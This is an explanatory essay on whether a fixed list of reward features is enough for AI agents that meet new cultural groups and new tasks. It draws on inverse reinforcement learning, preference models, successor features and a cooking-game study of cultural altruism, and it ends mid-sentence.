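# Whether a fixed set of reward features is enough for AI agents that meet new groups of people and new tasks

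## What reward features are and when a fixed set would be enough

Many AI agents choose actions using a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number for how good it is. The agent tries to make that number, or its total over time, as large as it can. A reward function usually works from a short list of measurable properties, which researchers call reward features. Each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts for a given person, group or task, and whether more of it is better or worse.

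Designers tend to fix the list of reward features early and leave the weights adjustable. That works as long as the people around the agent care about things on the list. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the play of two cultural groups in a cooking game. *Culturally-attuned AI*, their paper, leaves open what new features, if any, an agent would need when it meets new groups on a novel task. The answer depends a good deal on what "need" means, and a toy case makes that easier to define.

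### A robot with two features

A delivery robot picks routes through a town using two features its designers gave it: the minutes a route takes and the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest pedestrian it passes. Time has a weight of −1, so each minute lowers a route's score by one point. Distance has a weight of +2 in neighbourhoods where people are cautious and +1 where they are hurried.

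| Route | Minutes | Metres to nearest pedestrian | Score, cautious weights | Score, hurried weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street | 10 | 1 | −8 | −9 |
| Canal path | 14 | 4 | −6 | −10 |

The cautious neighbourhood gets the canal path and the hurried one gets Market Street. This is the easier case, called weight adaptation, because the features stay the same and only their weights change.

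In general the linear form is

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_k f_k(x)

where x is an outcome, f₁ to f_k are its feature values and w₁ to w_k are the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for highway driving, where the features might include following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, and a slight preference for the middle lane. They admitted that they could drive competently and still couldn't confidently write down the weights. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the same idea in terms of a person's values: take the extent to which each feature is present, multiply by how much the person likes that feature, and add up.

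The linear form is restrictive. Suppose people in a third neighbourhood like the robot to pass at about two metres, close enough to greet and far enough not to bump into anyone. No single weight on distance can rank two metres above both one metre and three. A neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable parameters, could represent this preference using the same two inputs.

The network can use only the information in its inputs. If residents dislike the noise of the wheels on cobblestones, its output can depend on that noise only to the extent that time and distance happen to track it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe any finite feature list as a truncation of the full space of reward functions, and note that the restriction holds whether the features are combined by a linear sum or a neural network.

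### Where the weights come from

The weights can be learned from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose the robot's designers follow a human courier for a month. In Abbeel and Ng's method, they first compute the courier's average feature totals, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy (a rule for choosing actions) and looks for the weights under which the courier outscores it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list with the first policy, and searches again for weights under which the courier outscores every policy on the list. It stops when the margin drops below a small tolerance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement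 Learning*, later gave the approach a probabilistic form, which suits demonstrators who usually, but not always, act well.

The other common source is pairwise comparison. People who can't demonstrate a task can often still say which of two results they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns those answers into evidence about the reward function by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

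With the cautious weights above, the canal path scores two points more than Market Street, so the model predicts that a resident picks it about 88% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies this model of choice to language models, where A and B are two responses to the same prompt and the fitted function is a reward model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies it to robot arms, where A and B are two paths the arm could take.

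### What "fixed" can mean

The oldest kind of fixed feature set is written by hand. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the world is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the features are 64 yes-or-no indicators, one for each block of the grid. A designer has to write the features again whenever the setting changes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that arrives on a factory floor to handle chairs. The robot can infer what matters to the workers if its makers supplied features for chair orientation and the angle of the leg, but otherwise the workers have to keep correcting a robot whose features don't match their corrections.

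A fixed set of features can also be learned rather than written by hand. Barreto and colleagues learn features by training a reward model on comparisons from many different raters. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only that user's weights, which is a simple classification problem that can be solved with a few examples. This assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of general features, which may well hold for people who resemble the raters. But if a property made no difference to any rater's choices, there is no obvious way for training to include it in the features, and it can't be added after they are frozen.

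A set of features is hardest to classify when the number of features is fixed but their content can change. Suppose the robot has a third feature, "distance from whatever these residents want it to avoid". The places to avoid differ between neighbourhoods, but the robot always has three features. Whether the set is fixed depends on how those places are identified. If the robot shipped with a complete procedure for identifying them, such as a language model that reads a description of the neighbourhood and lists the places, then the third feature and the procedure together form one complicated feature, which is as fixed as the other two and can be wrong in the same way. If residents mark the places on a map after the robot arrives, the robot has received new information about what to measure, which counts as feature acquisition even though it still has three features.

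### Three tests of whether a set is enough

People who disagree about whether a fixed set of features is enough often mean different things by "enough". I split it into three tests and define each using the robot example.

A set of features passes the representation test if some reward function over them ranks the outcomes as the people do, whether or not anyone could find that function. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes this requirement as making the person's true objective "realizable". The paper proposes a stricter measure, which scores how closely a linear map can turn the robot's features into the person's own features across all situations and subtracts a penalty for every extra feature. A robot could rank every route exactly as the residents do and still score badly if it did so without the residents' concepts.

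The learnability test is whether a learning method can find that function from the available data. A method can fail this test because the data are poor, even if the features are adequate. If the courier's quick routes were also always empty, a month of observation can't separate the weight on time from the weight on distance to people. Merker and colleagues study a similar case in which a person teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. Distance to people is on the robot's list of features, but the demonstrations give a misleading weight for it. Their remedy keeps the same list, but the robot discards what it inferred about the badly taught features and asks for comparisons between paths that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a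 few.

More data doesn't always help, though. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restate a long-standing result that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify a unique reward function. For example, a function that scores every route zero makes every route optimal, so it fits any courier's behaviour.

The behaviour test asks whether optimising the learned function gives outcomes that the people accept. This is the one residents would actually notice, and an agent can pass it without having found the right weights. Abbeel and Ng's proof is short. Write μ for a policy's expected feature totals. In the linear form, the value of the policy is w · μ. If the robot's totals lie within a distance ε of the courier's, then for any weights w of length at most one,

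|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(courier)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(robot) − μ(courier)‖ ≤ ε.

So the robot does nearly as well as the courier by the courier's own standards, whatever those are, provided they're linear in the features. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still presents matching the totals as sufficient and recovering the true weights as unnecessary. The number of demonstrations needed for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, so listing everything that might matter means collecting more demonstrations.

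The guarantee covers only the streets on which the robot matched the courier. In another town, the robot has to plan from its weights, and if they are wrong it can now choose the wrong route. The guarantee also needs the true reward to lie within the features. Where it doesn't, Abbeel and Ng show that the robot's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error at any single state. They call this graceful degradation, which is fair when the features miss only a small part of the reward, but it's not much comfort if they miss what people care about most.

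An agent that fails on representation can still pass the behaviour test. If the robot has no feature for noise but its best routes all happen to run on smooth asphalt, it will be quiet enough that nobody complains.

### Two routes with identical features

The simplest failure of the representation test can be shown without statistics. Suppose a robot can take either Hill Road or Orchard Lane. Both routes take 12 minutes and pass the nearest pedestrian at 3 metres. Orchard Lane crosses a field that a newly arrived community holds sacred as a burial ground, so its members want the robot to take Hill Road.

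Any reward function over the robot's features has the form R(x) = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the pair of feature values and g is any function whatever. Then

R(Hill Road) = g(12, 3) = R(Orchard Lane).

To represent the newcomers' preference, g would have to give Hill Road a strictly higher score, and no g does. The argument assumes nothing about the form of g, so it applies to linear sums, neural networks of any size and lookup tables. Both routes score −6 with the cautious weights, and they also tie with any other weights.

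The tie also affects learning, because under the Bradley-Terry model two equal scores give a predicted preference of 50% whatever the weights are. If all hundred newcomers choose Hill Road, the model still predicts 50%, and their answers leave the weights unchanged because no other weights would improve the prediction. The robot therefore can't distinguish a unanimous religious objection from noise using its data alone. Merker and colleagues likewise note that a pair of paths in their own questions gives no information if the paths agree on every feature the answer can depend on.

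*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) extends the argument from single outcomes to whole policies. Its example is a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, which heads right and then moves back and forth between the two cells with the highest rewards. The mirror-image policy heads left and does the same between the two cells with the lowest rewards. Both policies have the same expected total for the learner's feature, so a learner that matches the teacher's total perfectly may end up with either one.

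The teacher can do better by demonstrating a worse policy. If it shuttles between the middle cell and the one to its right, the only other simple policy with the same total shuttles between the middle cell and the one to its left, which limits how badly the learner can do. The best demonstration therefore depends on whether the learner has the full set of features.

Haug and colleagues also measure the mismatch with a quantity they call the teaching risk. It is the most that true reward can rise when the true features change but the learner's features do not, with the true weights scaled to length one and the change limited to length at most one. They use it to bound how far the learner can fall short.

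For the delivery robot the only such change is in whether a route crosses the burial ground. If the newcomers' weights are −1 for a minute, +2 for a metre and −10 for crossing, the teaching risk is 10/√(1 + 4 + 100), or about 0.98 out of a possible 1. For the older residents, who give the field no weight, it's zero. (The exact figure depends on the units, since measuring time in seconds would change the weights.)

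If a group consistently ranks a finite number of outcomes, some reward function over the features reproduces that ranking exactly when the group is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same feature values. When this condition holds, the function can assign each combination of feature values the rank of its outcomes, though the result may be a lookup table that no one could learn from a realistic amount of data. The condition doesn't guarantee that a linear function will work. The neighbourhood that likes two metres meets the condition but still needs a more flexible function. The newcomers need another feature because they don't meet it.

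"The same feature values" has to mean the same values of the reward function's inputs. Many reward functions score each step and add up the scores. If such a function is non-linear, two routes with equal feature totals can get different scores when their individual steps differ, so the proof applies only to routes whose feature values match step by step.

### Feeding in everything

A reward function could use all the raw data instead of a fixed list of features, but it would be harder to learn. Lang and Forré's framework includes this as a limiting case, in which every possible transition from one state to the next is its own feature. Such a reward function can easily represent people's preferences, at least those that add up over steps. However, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that with raw inputs a great many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, and separating them takes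 a large and varied body of human data. For example, a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop may also, by chance, have kept it upright the whole time, so the demonstration fits a reward for either behavior.

Raw data wouldn't solve the burial ground problem either. If the inputs include map coordinates, the robot could learn from enough complaints to stay off that stretch of Orchard Lane, but this wouldn't help in the next town, where the coordinates are different. If the inputs are camera images, an unmarked burial ground may look like any other field. It is sacred because of its history and what people believe about it, and the robot's sensors don't record those. So "use everything" in practice means using a longer list of things the designers thought to measure.

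### New task, new group, or both

The robot's two features could pass all three tests for the older residents, but they failed when the newcomers arrived, even though the robot, the streets and the routes had not changed. Whether a feature set is enough therefore depends on who is choosing and which outcomes they are choosing among, and it can change in different ways.

A new group ranks the same outcomes differently. Barreto and colleagues distinguish predicting how known raters will judge new material from predicting the choices of people who supplied no data. Their method is meant for the second problem. It refits the weights on a fixed set of features, so it can serve a new person only if some weighting of those features can express that person's preferences.

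A new task gives the same people new outcomes to rank. Suppose the robot switches from parcels to hot soup. The residents always disliked spills, but parcels don't spill, so no amount of parcel data could have revealed that tilt matters to them. Even similar tasks can have very different relevant features. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the same arm carries a kitchen utensil in one scene and a cup of coffee in the other. Each scene has four relevant features, but only the horizontal distance to the person appears in both. Part of the difference comes from how the designers described the features, since "distance to the stove" and "distance to the laptop" could both be "distance to something the robot shouldn't touch". But keeping the cup upright has no counterpart in the utensil scene.

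Oliveira and colleagues asked about the case where both the task and the group are new, which is harder than either change alone because there is nothing familiar to compare against. Suppose the newcomers order soup and reject the route the robot took. They may care more about time than the older residents do, because soup gets cold. They may object to the spill, as anyone would. Or they may object to the route crossing the field. New weights would fix the first complaint but not the other two, and the operators can't tell from a single rejection which complaint the newcomers have.

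## An experiment with two cultural groups in a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues tested parts of this question before posing it. They learned a reward function from each of two groups playing the same cooking game, then applied both functions in new kitchens and later in a game about money. The study is small and its features are simple, so a reader can check by hand what the features can express.

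### The game

The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which chefs cook orders against the clock. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens and keep separate scores. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave an onion for the other on a square between the kitchens, called the cooperation bridge, but doing so takes time away from cooking.

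Everyone played three 60-second rounds, first on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. The other chef was always a bot, though the participants didn't know that. In Rounds 1 and 3 the bot had the worse kitchen, and it called for help each time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 the participants had the worse kitchen. A random half of them got a bot that left onions on the bridge, and the rest got one that never shared.

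The 300 participants were US adults recruited online; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Their pay didn't depend on how many soups they delivered. Earlier researchers had described Latino culture in the US as more collectivist, so Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more.

In Round 1, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). But the groups overlap a lot, and the gap of 0.10 is less than half of either group's standard deviation (0.28 and 0.21, respectively). A single reward function per group therefore describes an average that fits many of the group's members badly. *CRISP* (2026), which also builds reward models for cultural norms, cautions against using such models to make assumptions about people based on their cultural identity alone.

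Some of the gap between the cultural groups may be due to gender. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women in Round 1, and that this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino sample but only 22% of the White sample. If the two effects add, that imbalance would account for roughly a third to a half of the raw gap. The cultural difference stayed significant when they controlled for gender, age and politics. However, they sorted the training data by cultural group only, so the learned reward functions probably reflect some of the gender difference too.

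### Eighteen numbers

For training data, Oliveira and colleagues divided the play from Round 1 into trips, each starting when the participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion landed on the bridge (a sharing trip) or in the participant's own pot (a cooking trip). Of the 2,958 trips, 476 were sharing trips. They trained one reward function on the Latino participants' trips and one on the White participants' trips. For comparison, they also trained a fully altruistic one on sharing trips and a non-altruistic one on cooking trips.

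All four functions take the same inputs:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Agent's position relative to the onion store | 2 |
| Agent's position relative to the bridge | 2 |
| Agent's position relative to the stove | 2 |
| Direction the agent faces | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, onion in hand | 4 |
| Onion on the bridge (yes or no) | 1 |
| Onions in the pot (yes or no) | 1 |
| Agent has an onion (yes or no) | 1 |
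| Other agent has an onion (yes or no) | 1 |

A small neural network turns these 18 numbers into a reward. It is trained with a method derived from Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method. The training starts from an arbitrary reward function, finds a policy that does well on it, and counts how often that policy visits each state of the game. It then raises the reward for states that the humans visited more often than the policy did, lowers it for states they visited less often, and repeats.

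Oliveira and colleagues divided the average reward per step on a sharing trip by the average on a cooking trip. This sharing ratio measures how highly a reward function values sharing, not how many onions were given away. The Latino function had a higher ratio than the White one, and both fell between the two comparison functions. Both groups' functions put a high value on onions in the pot, but the Latino function similarly put more value on sharing features, namely an onion on the bridge and the other agent having one.

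So one list of features with two sets of learned values was enough to reproduce the order of the groups. This is weight adaptation in the broad sense, although a neural network doesn't have one weight per feature as a linear sum does.

The 18 features leave out the scores, the clock and the bot's calls for help, which the players could all see on the screen. Two moments can therefore have identical features even though the bot has called for help in only one of them. By the identical-features argument, no function of these features can represent a person who helps when asked but not otherwise.

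The features also leave out the other chef's longer walk. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned functions may implicitly capture fairness as well as altruism, since the player with the better kitchen gives something up for the player with the worse one. It's hard to see how they could capture fairness, because the bot had the same disadvantage in every training trip and no feature measures it. If the agent were paired with a chef who had a shorter walk, the function would still give the same reward for the same 18 numbers.

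### Six new kitchens

In the first test of generalisation, Oliveira and colleagues kept the same game but moved the players, the onion store and the counters to create six new layouts. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. They applied the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training, which they call first-order generalisation.

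The Latino function had the higher sharing ratio in all six layouts. Both functions had relatively high ratios in the three layouts where sharing required the shorter trip, so the distance required to help also affected the result.

This is decent evidence that the functions hadn't just memorised one floor plan. Position relative to the bridge or the stove means much the same thing in any kitchen, and the designers chose it partly because it's useful for this game. But people played only the original layout, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would still have shared more when the bridge was far away, or how much more. The test shows that the order of the two agents is stable, but it can't show whether that order matches how people would behave in a new layout.

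### From onions to money

The second test used a new game instead of the cooking game. At each step, an agent either keeps its money or donates one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the poorer agent with 2. Each loses 1 unit per step, or 2 units with a probability of 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. On average, the first agent receives about 1.3 units per step and loses 1.2. The poorer agent loses the same amount but receives only about a quarter of a unit per step, so it soon runs out of money without donations.

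Sixteen of the 18 numbers play no part in this game. Oliveira and colleagues kept the other two by rewriting them. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They say plainly that they made this association by hand, on the assumption that an agent could recognise an onion as one kind of resource. The values came over from the cooking game unchanged:

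| Feature | Latino | White | Fully altruistic | Non-altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have the resource | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other agent has the resource | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers also added a penalty of −1 whenever the agent's own balance reached zero. The agents then learned a policy by trial and error over 100,000 simulated games. The agent with the Latino values donated more often than the one with the White values. Both agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

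Rewriting the feature list takes judgement. The mapping uses onions in the pot for "I have the resource", although the original list contains "agent has onion", which looks like a more obvious match. For the other agent, it uses an onion in the hand. It drops "onion on bridge", the feature closest to the act of giving. A designer who kept that feature could have ended up with an agent that values giving for its own sake and might donate even to someone rich.

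Another problem is that the value of 0.27, the one number that separates the two agents in the donation game, seems to reflect generosity only indirectly. A training trip ends when the onion reaches the bridge, before the other chef can pick it up. The value for "other agent has onion" therefore seems to come from whatever the other chef was already carrying during the trip, such as an earlier gift or an onion from its own store. This may well track generosity, since a chef who has received more gifts is more often carrying one.

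### What 0.08 and 0.27 imply

Both features in the donation game are yes-or-no, so the reward at a single step depends only on who has more than nothing:

| Agent's balance | Other's balance | Reward, White values | Reward, Latino values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 50 | −0.92 | −0.73 |

A neighbour with 1 unit counts as much in the reward as a neighbour with 50. The agent's policy can still treat them differently, because it takes both balances into account and a neighbour with 1 unit will have nothing left by the next step. The features can therefore represent a preference that nobody runs out, but not a preference for equal shares, because an even split and a very uneven one earn the same reward as long as both agents have something. If a group cared about equality for its own sake, replacing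 0.27 with another value would not capture that preference.

If the penalty applies at every step the agent spends at zero, it duplicates the "I have the resource" feature, because the balance is zero exactly when that feature is off. The penalty then doubles the gap between having and not having the resource from 1 point to 2, and this doubling didn't come from any participant. The agent with the Latino values gives up 2 points for each step it spends at zero and gains 0.27 for each step the other agent has money, so it would take more than seven such steps to make up for one. With the White values it would take 25. Even the "fully altruistic" agent gives twice as much weight to having money itself as to the other agent having it. A donated unit covers at most one step of the other agent's expenses, so all of these agents should give mainly what they can spare, which fits the behaviour Oliveira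 and colleagues describe.

The numbers are also scaled, so 0.27 doesn't mean that Latino participants value a stranger's holdings at 27% of their own. The people's sharing rates differ by a factor of 1.7 and the transferred values by a factor of 3.4, but there is no reason for the two ratios to match.

Was it ever possible for the agent with the White values to come out as the more generous one? Hardly. For any policy, let A be the total reward the agent expects from its own balance, and B the number of steps for which it expects the other agent to have money, with later steps counting for less in both. The policy's value is A + 0.08B with the White values and A + 0.27B with the Latino values. If each agent has found its best policy, then

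A(White) + 0.08 B(White) ≥ A(Latino) + 0.08 B(Latino)

A(Latino) + 0.27 B(Latino) ≥ A(White) + 0.27 B(White).

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves 0.19 B(Latino) ≥ 0.19 B(White). The agent with the Latino values therefore keeps the other player supplied with money for at least as long as the agent with the White values does, and it can only do this by donating. This is true for any length of game and any level of expenses, so it's not very surprising that the result held when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the length of the game and changed the odds of a larger expense.

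The two agents rank in this order almost entirely because 0.27 is larger than 0.08 and the researchers carried those numbers over to the donation game. The study has no human data on whether people's generosity with onions predicts their generosity with money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having both groups play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI is culturally misaligned. A mismatch is a reasonable worry, because in an experiment they cite by Lee Cronk, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

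### Players who had been helped

The human data also contain an effect that the agents couldn't have learned. Participants who received onions in Round 2 shared about twice as many per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1 (p < 0.0001). Participants whose bot never shared stayed at about the same level (p = 0.44). Because the helpful bot was assigned at random, the help probably caused the increase. By Round 3 the difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant.

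In both Round 1 and Round 3, a participant may stand at the onion store holding an onion while the bot's hands are empty. All 18 numbers can be identical in the two rounds, because every feature describes the present state of the kitchen and none records what happened earlier. No reward function over these features can then give the two moments different rewards, so reciprocity is a missing feature in the strict sense.

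The agents learned only from Round 1, so their training data didn't include the effect. Adding Round 3 wouldn't have helped, because the network would have learned some average of people who had received help and people who hadn't. In a University of Washington press release, the senior author Rajesh Rao predicted that the approach would scale with the amount and variety of culture-specific data. That may be true of the values the network assigns to its features, but it can't be true of reciprocity unless the network's inputs change.

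Training a separate reward function for people who have just received help, instead of changing the features, would in effect still add a feature. The agent would have to record whether help arrived in order to choose which function to use.

### What remains open

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow. It covers two groups from one country and a single behaviour, in a game with one obvious way to be generous. Players who helped lost only time, and the researchers note that paying people per soup might have changed the difference between the groups. They also engineered the features for this game. They would like future agents to learn features that work across many tasks, though they expect such features to be harder to interpret than "other agent has onion".

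The researchers name two main unknowns for new groups on a novel task. One is how much data an agent would need to adapt an existing reward function or learn a new one. The other is how to handle new features, including whether designers should build them in or the agent should learn them from people. Their experiment partly resolves the second. Moving from onions to money required no new information about the world, but a person had to decide what the old features meant in the new game. Reciprocity would have required a new feature even if the task had stayed the same.

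No replication or published critique of the study had come to light by October 2026. The closest later work on the question about data is Villin and Dimitrakakis's *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines when an observer can separate how much agents care about others from what they want for themselves. In their model, each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others. They prove that watching a single group generally isn't enough, but that an observer who sees every agent in two groups that behave differently enough can recover the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

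They also ran a cooking experiment with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. From 1,000 recordings of one pair, their method estimated altruism with an error of 0.076, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same number of recordings spread over all three pairs, the error fell to 0.008. The model assumes that the chefs know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, which would be strong assumptions to make about people.

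Still, the ambiguity they describe could affect the transfer from onions to money. In Round 1 every participant played with the same scripted bot in the same kitchen. Someone who shared a lot may have cared about the other chef, or may not have cared much about soups that earned no money. These two kinds of people would look alike in the cooking game but could behave very differently with their savings. The donation game gives "I have the resource" a value of 1 for both groups, which assumes the first explanation. Watching the same people with different partners, or paying them for each soup, might help separate the two explanations.

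## New tasks with the same features

The agents in the donation game played 100,000 simulated games to learn how to act on their values. A fixed set of features helps most when only an agent's goals change, because an agent that has already practised in the environment can then skip most of this training. If it has recorded how much of each feature its old policies collect, it can score those policies again with the new weights.

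### Feature totals

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call these records successor features. They are the totals of each feature that a policy will collect from now on, with later steps counting for less:

ψ(s, a) = E[f(x₁) + γ f(x₂) + γ² f(x₃) + …]

Here s is the current situation, a is the next action, x₁, x₂ and so on are the steps that follow, and f(x) is the list of feature values at step x. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and E is an average over chance events. Abbeel and Ng's method matched the same totals but computed them once for a whole policy instead of for every situation and action.

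If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is

Q(s, a) = E[w · f(x₁) + γ w · f(x₂) + …] = w · ψ(s, a).

The weights w come outside the average because they are the same at every step. They depend on the task and are just a short list of numbers, whereas the totals ψ depend on the environment and the policy and are slow to learn.

Suppose policy A collects feature totals of (10, 2) and policy B collects (3, 8). On an old task with weights (0.8, 0.2), A scores 8.4 and B scores 4.0. On a new task with weights (0.2, 0.8), A scores 3.6 and B scores 7.0, so the agent switches to B without having practised the new task.

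The agent can estimate the new weights itself by using regression on the first rewards it receives. But people rarely give a numerical reward at every step, so an agent that serves people usually has to learn its weights from demonstrations or comparisons.

### Combining old policies

The agent can do better than follow one old policy throughout. In generalised policy improvement, at every step it scores each available action under each stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it follows B until B has only (1, 2) left to collect, worth 1.8, while A would still collect (9, 1) from the same spot, worth 2.6. The agent switches to A and ends up with more than B alone would have earned.

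Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, provided the totals are accurate. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new task:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (F × distance to the nearest solved task + ε)

The distance is between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has already found an optimal policy. F is the largest length of the feature list at any step, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of its stored policies' value on the new task.

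With γ = 0.9, F = 1 and no estimation error, the agent loses at most 2 points on a task at a distance of 0.1 from a solved one. If the new weights have length one, every possible total lies between −10 and 10, so at a distance of 1 the bound, which permits a loss of 20 points, guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees good results only near solved tasks, although real agents often do better than a worst-case bound.

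In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on its way to a goal. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, which started a new task each time, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that also reused old policies.

In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions and also improved at eight targets it never trained on. This result is a bit less surprising given that the designers had included the distances to all 12 targets in the features, so the features already covered the test tasks.

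The theory also assumes that only the reward changes. Oliveira and colleagues kept the same features in their six new kitchens, but moving the counters changes how many steps everything takes, so an agent would have to relearn its feature totals.

### When the features can't express the new reward

Now suppose B also collects 5 units of something that isn't on the list and has a weight of −1, while A collects none.

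| Policy | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Unlisted feature | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The agent picks B and loses 1.6 points. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the bound to cases like this one. Write r for the true reward, r′ for a nearby reward that the features can express, and r_j for the rewards of the solved tasks. Then

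shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (max |r − r′| + min_j max |r′ − r_j| + ε).

The added first term measures the largest gap at any single step between what people want and what the features can express. Solving more tasks shrinks the second term and better estimates shrink ε, but neither affects the first term. With γ = 0.9, a gap of one point at a single step adds 20 points to the bound, even if the agent rarely gets near that step.

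The researchers tested how much this matters in practice in a simulated 3D room with four types of object. Each task assigned a reward to each type. They first trained an agent on tasks that covered all four types separately, and it produced very good policies for new tasks almost at once. It also handled objects to avoid, although it had trained only with positive rewards.

They then retrained the agent on tasks that always rewarded the third and fourth types equally. Its features no longer distinguished those two types, so by the identical-features argument it couldn't represent a task that valued them differently. This hurt performance in some cases, but the overall effect was small. That is encouraging, but the agent could still represent both objects and had lost only the distinction between them, which is a milder loss than having no feature at all for something people care about.

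Being able to express a new task's reward isn't enough for an agent to do the task well, either. Barreto and colleagues point out that if every training reward had been negative instead of positive, the features could still express the same tasks. But the best policy in training would then have been to stand still, and a library of policies that all stand still is useless when a new task rewards picking things up.

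### Fitting the weights badly

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) counts a generalisation of successor features among the most popular frameworks for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises without a reward and must act well as soon as somebody specifies one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes planning and further training at that stage, so only the weights can change. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) states the familiar result that the resulting policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

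When the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the choice of weights matters more. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual method, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared error. An error of 5 points at one goal state adds about as much to that total as an error of half a point at each of 99 ordinary states. The weights can therefore fit the reward well at nearly every state but badly at the few states the agent should be heading for.

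They prove that the agent's shortfall is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by the difference between the states it visits and the states an optimal agent would visit. An inaccurate reward therefore does no harm if it leads the agent to the same states as an optimal agent. Their method starts from the usual weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between the scores of high-reward and low-reward states, without moving too far from the original fit.

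Changing how the weights are chosen, while keeping the same features and policies, improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid control tasks with frequent rewards. In one maze task, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 67.3% with one set of features and from 77.5% to 88.8% with another. Results got worse in a few other cases, but the improvements mean that some failures that look like missing features are caused by badly chosen weights. The method still can't distinguish between two states with the same feature values.

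### A feature that stood for something else

Fitted weights can also hide a missing feature. Suppose the agent in the earlier example estimates its weights from the rewards it receives while following B, and the unlisted feature occurs in constant proportion to feature 2. The regression attributes the unlisted feature's penalty to feature 2 and lowers that feature's weight from 0.8 to 0.175. B then scores 2.0 and A scores 2.35, so the agent correctly picks A. But it undervalues feature 2 on every task, including those where the unlisted feature never appears.

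The same thing can happen when nothing is missing. Suppose the delivery robot learns in a town where people want quiet routes and every quiet stretch runs beside water. Its features include quiet minutes and waterside minutes, which are equal on every route it sees. Only the sum of the two weights affects its predictions, so the data fit (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) equally well. In the next town the waterfront is full of restaurants:

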